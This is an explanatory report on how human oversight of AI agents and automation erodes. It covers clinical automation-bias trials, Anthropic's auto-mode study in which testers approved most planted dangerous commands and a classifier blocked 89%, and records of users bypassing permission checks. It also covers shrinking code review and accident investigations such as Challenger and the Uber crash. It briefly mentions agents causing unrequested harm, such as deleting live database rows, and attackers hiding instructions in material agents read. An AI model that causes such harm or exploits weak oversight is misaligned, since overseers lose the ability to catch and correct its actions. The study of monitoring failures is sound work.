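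Participants could choose whether to use the AI. About 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The course didn't prevent the effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap includes some benefit from sound advice, as it did for the mammograms.

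Doctors sometimes reach the same wrong answer as an AI without having seen it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations they saw an AI assistant's suggestions, and in the others the assistant ran without showing them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Counting every shared mistake as deference would have overstated deference about threefold.

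The assistant also helped. Doctors who used it included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors without it. The comparison group couldn't look anything up. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

People ignore good advice too. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors in these trials both accepted bad recommendations and failed to benefit from good ones, which suggests that their main difficulty was telling the two apart.

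Sánchez suggests this may be because a radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as producing it. No trial has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, reviewing an AI agent's long plan should be harder than reviewing a mark on an image. The problem may also have little to do with machines. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert.

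### Attention over time and rare errors

In the classic experiment on vigilance, run in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. The task needed no expertise, and they had no automated advice, so automation bias can't explain the decline.

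People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search computer images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People tend to give up sooner on an image after seeing 99 without a target.

Researchers usually plant far more errors in laboratory experiments than a reviewer would meet at work. An error rate of one in three lets them gather enough data from a few doctors in an afternoon, whereas standard reading in routine breast screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. If reviewers of AI agents also miss more errors when errors are rare, these experiments will overstate the share of errors they catch at work. But people may also take more care at work, where mistakes have consequences, so laboratory catch rates could be either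 too high or too low.

Better machines make fewer errors, but they also give people a reason to try less hard. In a field experiment by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with worse AI.

Improving a system can therefore leave its users no safer if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 20 wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 1 wrong action in 100 gets through. A new version gets only 1 action in 40 wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 60% of the errors. The same 1 in 100 still gets through, even though the reviewer can truthfully report that the agent made fewer errors.

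It is hard to tell from a person's behaviour whether their attention has slipped. In the mammography experiment, the average time radiologists spent on each mammogram fell as the session went on, according to RSNA. They could have been getting careless or just getting used to the software. Researchers can tell which only by planting errors and checking whether the radiologists catch them.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

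Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran a coding study with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

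The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them objected, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
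| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added little even as a second check after the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At the hypothetical firm described earlier, where each check costs $2, a check by a reviewer this ineffective would be worth at most $1.36.

With so many testers, chance would rarely shift the 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. It is harder to know which reviewers the figure describes. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that no command could do real harm there, which would make approving a destructive one reasonable. They also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment can't show which of these opposing effects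 was stronger.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The drop looks like a loss of vigilance over time, but it could also have happened because each harmless prompt made danger seem rarer. The study didn't vary time and rarity separately. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts might have been clicking quickly from the start, and part of the drop would reflect a difference between careful and careless people.

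A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and it doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a handful, the classifier would mostly have been judging the same few commands repeatedly, so the study would have tested it much less thoroughly than it tested people.

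Anthropic chose this comparison and sells the product that did better in it. It tested its classifier against people who were answering routine prompts, often dozens of them, while trying to finish other work. It didn't test people who saw only a few risky requests a day, had time to read them, and knew they would be held responsible for mistakes, so the study can't show that human review has to be this poor.

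The company replies that most people do review this way, citing users' 97% approval rate. Its stated aim was to find out whether auto mode is as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, so the right comparison is a habituated reviewer rather than an ideal one whom hardly anyone employs. However, the company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that the format of a request affects how people review it. People can reject a plan for reasons other than safety, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe actions, but it does suggest that they read some requests.

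The experiment therefore gives someone who has been approving everything a good reason to switch to the classifier, but it gives a careful reviewer a much weaker reason to stop reviewing. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. This advice would make little sense if a person could never catch more than one in seven dangerous commands.

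The study also did not test a combination of classifier and person, which might do better than either alone. The classifier could approve routine actions and pass only the doubtful ones to a person, who would then see few requests and have good reason to suspect each one. Auto mode already does a little of this. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude may ask the user for permission, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. Nobody has published a catch rate for people in this position. It could well be higher than 13.6%, but people who see only flagged actions may also learn to treat the absence of a flag as proof of safety, as Chen's radiologists seemed to do.

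### Evidence that people can resist

Doctors in real clinics don't always appear to copy what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Some patients talked to a chatbot before the consultation, and it sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own. The researchers then checked whether a classifier could tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, which they call compelling evidence that doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's content.

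That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. When the chatbot and the doctor both gave a diagnosis, they usually agreed. If a chatbot mostly writes what a doctor would have written anyway, a copied diagnosis looks the same as an independent one. Wrong suggestions that doctors accepted would also be hard to detect if they were uncommon, because they would change only a few notes out of hundreds. The trial didn't plant errors or count how many the doctors caught. Still, it provides some reassurance that the chatbot hadn't changed doctors' notes wholesale, and it observed real patients, unlike any of the experiments with planted errors.

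Changes to the interface have reduced over-reliance in controlled conditions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from a language model, with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

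It isn't clear that these doctors were thinking more independently. They may have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. In ordinary use, language models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes, and the light would then be green despite the error.

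Radiologists did better when they could see which parts of an image had influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps that highlighted those areas. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating before forming their own followed wrong ratings 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% of the time with them. But the heatmaps always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Sánchez is sceptical of AI explanations in general, because a persuasive one can raise trust without helping anyone spot errors.

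Asking reviewers for an opinion before they see the machine's may do little to stop them from following its errors if they feel free to abandon that opinion. In the same study, radiologists who had already made their own reading revised it toward the AI's wrong rating in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as those who saw the AI's rating first followed it. The two figures measure slightly different things, and six radiologists are too few to settle the question.

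In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable and showing them how confident the system is, but his experiment tested neither. The trials of doctors who had completed AI courses don't show whether training helps, because every participant was trained.

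The benefits of a machine can also outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the reduced reading didn't seem to lead to more missed cancers. Some radiologists in the trial presumably deferred to the AI when it was wrong, but it helped more often than it misled. A hospital that reduces human reading because of this trial has evidence about the arrangement it is adopting, although the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

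Even attentive individuals with well-designed screens can't find every kind of failure. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An analysis of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, and Sánchez points out that nobody in that position can judge a system's accuracy across a whole population.

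### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to know what a correct answer looks like, and people learn this largely by doing the work. Automation reduces that practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, arguing that operators get less practice as a system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

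The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can help doctors spot adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Sánchez describes an observational study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

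The study did not assign these procedures at random, so the patients may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The season or other changes at the centres could also have played a part. The association between exposure to AI and lower detection remained clear after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded. The study also did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether they recovered. They may have lost no skill and only got used to waiting for a prompt, which would be just as dangerous when no prompt appears but much easier to reverse.

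Patients may still have been better off with AI. In a separate randomised trial with 685 patients, a detection system raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could therefore detect more adenomas overall while its doctors become worse at detecting them alone. This may be a good exchange for patients as long as the system works, but it is more worrying for oversight, because doctors need their unaided skill to catch the system's mistakes.

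The evidence about other skills is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity in the brain, but these findings don't show that they review text less well. They also cite research on experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts can let errors through even if the programmers' skills are intact. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential risk that careless oversight could affect the agents themselves, since developers often train models on human feedback.

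Beginners may face a different problem, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". A medical student who always asks a language model for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to distinguish a heart problem from a lung problem. The review cites studies in which trainees who relied more on AI did worse on measures of critical thinking, but these are correlations, and weaker students may ask for more help. A before-and-after study like the Polish one could not detect never-skilling, because a reviewer who has always worked with AI has no earlier performance without it to compare against.

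## Usage records: how people supervise agents at work

Unlike most of these experiments, records of ordinary use show people supervising agents in their own work.

### Approvals, saved rules and skipped checks

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have been paying less attention, though they still rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Newer models may also have made fewer requests worth refusing, and the users who refused most often may have switched to a different mode. Anthropic doesn't say which users or dates either figure covers, so the two may not be comparable.

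An approval rate is a poor guide to safety because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful reviewer who stops 80% of the dangerous requests would refuse 0.08% of all requests for that reason. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of them, the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, would refuse about 0.01%. Their approval rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the second reviewer would let through more than four times as many dangerous commands. To tell the two apart, someone would have to judge whether each approved action deserved approval, because a log of clicks doesn't show this.

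Settings files are more informative, because a saved rule removes a check however attentive the user is. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one allow-rule, a saved permission for certain shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

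A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of them may have had good reason, because Claude Code can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bypassed sessions used one. Still, the figures suggest that the programmer with a file full of saved permissions is a typical user, and that users had already removed much of the oversight in Claude Code before Anthropic changed the default.

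### From asking to automated checking

In March, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default, except for Enterprise customers and people who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider. They still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change, but Anthropic planned to switch them too within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps the following week.

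Since August, most new users have had to opt in to manual approval, which was previously the default. This makes later records harder to interpret, because a fall in manual approvals may show only that people rarely change their settings.

The new default strengthens oversight for some users. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, so a Python command that used to run unchecked now goes to the classifier.

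Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and people working on live databases may have been more likely to keep manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it were no safer. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of serious harm across all sessions in each mode, which would be more useful.

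The evidence for the October extension is weaker. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it also says the published data are specifically for Claude Code. Programmers can usually test code and undo changes before releasing them, but a user can't take back an email already sent to a customer. Anthropic may have tested the other apps privately, but if it didn't, it relaxed oversight there before it had the evidence.

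Other companies are moving in the same direction. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that the classifier in its Auto-review mode blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats in the mode have at least one interruption. These figures show that the mode is convenient, but they don't measure the share of dangerous actions it stops. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads than about accidental damage.

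### Weaker oversight, or oversight by exception

People who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at Claude Code users who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping, and usually lasts less than a minute.)

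Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same data, that experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

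Both readings fit the published averages. Suppose that people at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns in sessions without manual approval and 1% of turns in other sessions. If all sessions are equally long, the overall rate is 5% when 20% of sessions run without approval and 9% when 40% do. The whole increase would then come from people turning off manual approval more often, and they would be watching those sessions closely. But experienced users would also reach 9% if they interrupted 15% of turns in the sessions where they still approved actions and none in the rest. In that case, 40% of their sessions would run unsupervised.

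The reasons people interrupt also make a higher interruption rate weak evidence of safer supervision. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Some corrections presumably prevented damage, but most of these users seem to have been managing their work rather than guarding against danger. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

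Comparing new users with experienced ones can also mislead because some people stop using the product. Suppose 20 out of 100 new users let Claude run without approval. If 50 of the other 80 quit, 20 of the remaining 50 users run it without approval. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40% although nobody changed their behaviour. The users with 750 sessions are also unusual, because they had to average about five sessions a day to reach that number between September and the study's publication.

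Records from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, are more worrying. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, but a mistake may also be harder to spot afterwards. Claude made these classifications too, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages are probably lower. On the other hand, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

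Better data could distinguish between the two readings. Anthropic could publish interruption rates for sessions with and without manual approval, following the same users over time and comparing tasks of similar difficulty. It could also report whether users interrupted before or after a harmful action took effect, since someone who supervises by exception should catch at least some of these actions in time. Seeded tests, which place harmless imitations of dangerous actions among real ones, would measure more directly whether users catch them. If experienced users caught as many as beginners, that would be strong evidence that they had changed their method of supervision.

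### More code than people can review

Companies adopt agents largely to save labour, but someone still has to check what the agents produce. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. (Merging a pull request adds its changes to the company's code.)

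The company reached its goal in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase, though reviewers had to handle all of it. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

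If developers had spent the same number of hours on review, each pull request would have received 1/2.09, or 48%, of the time it used to get. Lines changed per developer grew faster, by a factor of about 2.4, so each changed line would have received about 42%. The measured load on each reviewer also roughly doubled, because total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5.

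| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Based on these figures, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, assuming that the 89% in the table also holds for early 2025. If total hours per developer stayed the same, skipping those requests would have let reviewers spend about 63% of the old time on each of the others, instead of 48%.

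Reviewers seem to have been short of time rather than overconfident in AI's work. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company applied the labels itself, and by the end about 90% of requests had one.

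The wait for a careful review had not fully recovered by 2026. Among merged requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure improved sooner because more requests bypassed careful review.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of requests merged stayed fairly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Neither measure is a sensitive test of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate, and developers reverse a change only if somebody notices the fault. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain.

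Whether the company relaxed human review too early therefore depends on how many defects its automated reviewers catch, which the study didn't measure. The company relaxed some review deliberately when it began approving some requests automatically. The falling share of requests with written comments looks more like oversight drift. The company's target counted merged requests, so carefully reviewing a colleague's code didn't raise a developer's own count. But a reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without commenting, and the records don't show how long anyone spent on the code.

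Studies of public code give a less consistent picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", people who run many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline came from changes in which projects the data covered.

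*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although requests from all five merged faster on average. Comments don't always show human attention, since review bots wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

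### When checking costs as much as it saves

Checking an agent's work can use up most of the time the agent saves. For example, a task might take a programmer 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent takes 5 minutes and checking its work properly takes 35. If one result in four is wrong and the programmer spends 60 minutes redoing it, that adds an average of 15 minutes per task. The total would be 55 minutes, so the agent would save only 5.

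A programmer who glances at each result for 2 minutes and misses every error spends 7 minutes per task and appears to save 53. But 48 of those minutes come from skipping the check and the repairs. One task in four now contains an undetected error, so skipping this work is worthwhile only if each error takes up less than 192 minutes of somebody's time. The programmer sees the saving the same day, while a colleague or a customer may lose time to the error months later.

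Much of the extra code that AI produces never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. With the newest agents, the cumulative effect was 180% more "commits", the individual changes that developers save, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

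Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that each release still needs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, if both count equally, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If A rises to 2.8, which is an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%.

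This creates a growing incentive to cut human work. In the same example, halving the human effort needed for each release would have raised output by 21% before the AI improved, but raises it by 83% afterwards. Instead of cutting review, a company could save effort on design, testing or deciding what to build, or buy better tools for reviewers. But dropping a review is quick and requires no upfront spending.

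Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows what good checking involves. The scientists there were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. They set a task, let the agent run without watching it continuously, and then studied its output and logs. Since their job was to find failures, they probably looked harder than a scientist with a deadline would.

They also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. A short prompt left it to choose its own method, sometimes badly. A long prompt spelled out the steps and supplied helper code, which could reduce errors, but writing it took up some of the scientist's time that the agent was supposed to save. It could also give away so much of the solution that the agent's success meant little. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

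A well-chosen check can take very little effort. In one task, the agent had to analyse video of a walking fly and label when each leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher first looked at a graph of the two front legs. If the lines didn't rise and fall in opposition, something had already gone wrong. He could check this at a glance, without reading the agent's code.

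A subtler mistake can go unnoticed in the same graph. The first frame of a video is numbered 0 in the programming language Python and 1 in MATLAB, another language. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. If the scientist accepted the result, a usage log would show only a completed task and an approval.

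## Accident investigations in other industries

Usage logs record what people approved but rarely show how an organisation came to accept less checking. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this from internal emails, interviews and recordings covering several years. Their best-known cases come from spaceflight, aviation and road transport.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known for years that the gas sometimes eroded these rings.

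In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage back to 1981. She calls the process the normalisation of deviance. When a shuttle flight damaged a ring, engineers formally recorded a possible danger, studied the damage, decided that they understood it, and officially accepted the risk. The next flights returned safely. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, so they accepted slightly more each time.

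Small steps like these add up quickly. If engineers always accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before, the limit can nearly triple after six decisions. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan recalls that engineers started work on the O-rings but "weren't rushing", because even the worst erosion hadn't made a joint fail. NASA waived its O-ring requirements and kept flying.

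The warnings were also ambiguous at the time. As Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's accidents, a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers didn't expect very unusual damage to happen again, and very common damage looked to them like normal behaviour. NASA did stop flights to repair dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but its schedule left no time for a thorough study of an unclear problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

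Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the rule for clean records described earlier, 24 successes can't rule out a failure rate of about one in eight, even if conditions are the same on every flight. Challenger's last launch was unusually cold. Engineers warned about the temperature, but by then they had to prove that flying was unsafe. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers.

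NASA's Flight Readiness Review might have caught the danger posed by the O-rings. It had four levels, encouraged argument and was open to everyone. However, the senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for evidence, so each review confirmed the previous decision. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The way information moved through NASA made the O-ring problem look less serious to the people in charge of oversight, even though nobody hid it and everyone at the agency knew about it. NASA had also cut its safety staff while increasing the number of flights.

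After the accident, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but left each space centre's safety staff under that centre's director and funded them from the activities they were supposed to check. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam struck it. NASA had seen foam break off on earlier flights and had come to accept that too.

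### Why the limit is hard to see

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) offers a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. People can usually do a job in several ways. Managers push them towards cheaper ways, and workers find easier ones through small day-to-day variations. The first pressure moves work away from bankruptcy and the second moves it away from exhaustion, but together they move it towards a limit beyond which accidents happen. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while someone keeps the campaigns going.

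Workers rarely see this limit because hazardous workplaces have several layers of protection. When one layer weakens, the others usually still prevent an accident, so nothing seems to change. Suppose a firm faces 1,000 dangerous situations a year and has three independent checks, each run by a different department and each missing one situation in 100. All three will miss the same situation about once in a thousand years. If one department becomes careless and misses half, the firm can expect an accident every 20 years, which is still rare enough that its managers may never see one. If a second department then does the same, there will be two or three accidents a year. The second lapse is this dangerous because the first had already weakened the firm's protection, which the second department's staff may not have known.

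Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had allowed too many passengers, excess loads on lorries, extra equipment on the ship and a hurried docking procedure. Each was trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen argues that without the final trigger, something else would probably have caused such an accident later.

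The model predicts a direction but not a speed, and a manager can't use it to judge how close the limit is. It is also hard to disprove, because if a company remains safe for decades, a defender can say that the company's safety campaigns balanced the other pressures. Rasmussen's practical advice is more useful than the model's predictions. He recommends finding the limits of safe operation and making them visible, because people tend to use up any extra margin a designer adds.

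### A test car with one supervisor

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigated the crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though it trained its human operators to do so.

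The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

Uber had weakened or limited several other protections:

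| Protection | Before the crash | Uber's reason | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Uber removed this person in September–October 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to label events during a drive | Uber restored the role |
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system drove | The radars could interfere, and the brakes couldn't rank conflicting commands | Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on |
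| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed for one second, and not used merely to soften a crash | The delay avoided braking for false alarms and let the operator take over | Uber removed both restrictions |
| Video checks on operators | Rare, usually after someone reported a problem | The NTSB gives none | A camera detects when the driver looks away, sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |

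The tablet was evidence that one person could do both jobs, but not that one person would keep watching the road. Uber's decision was therefore premature in the sense used here. Uber said the change let it run more test vehicles. Pedestrians and other drivers bore much of the added risk. Competition didn't force every company to make this choice. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators in its test vehicles.

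A second operator might not have saved Herzberg, because that person's main job was to label events on a laptop. But the driver would have found it harder to watch television for an entire trip with a colleague in the next seat. There is stronger evidence that Volvo's braking system would have helped. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in a British test with a real car and a dummy, the car also avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

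Uber had been warned about distraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It may have missed many more, since it rarely checked unless somebody complained. It also kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate how common violations were. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently received an award for her performance.

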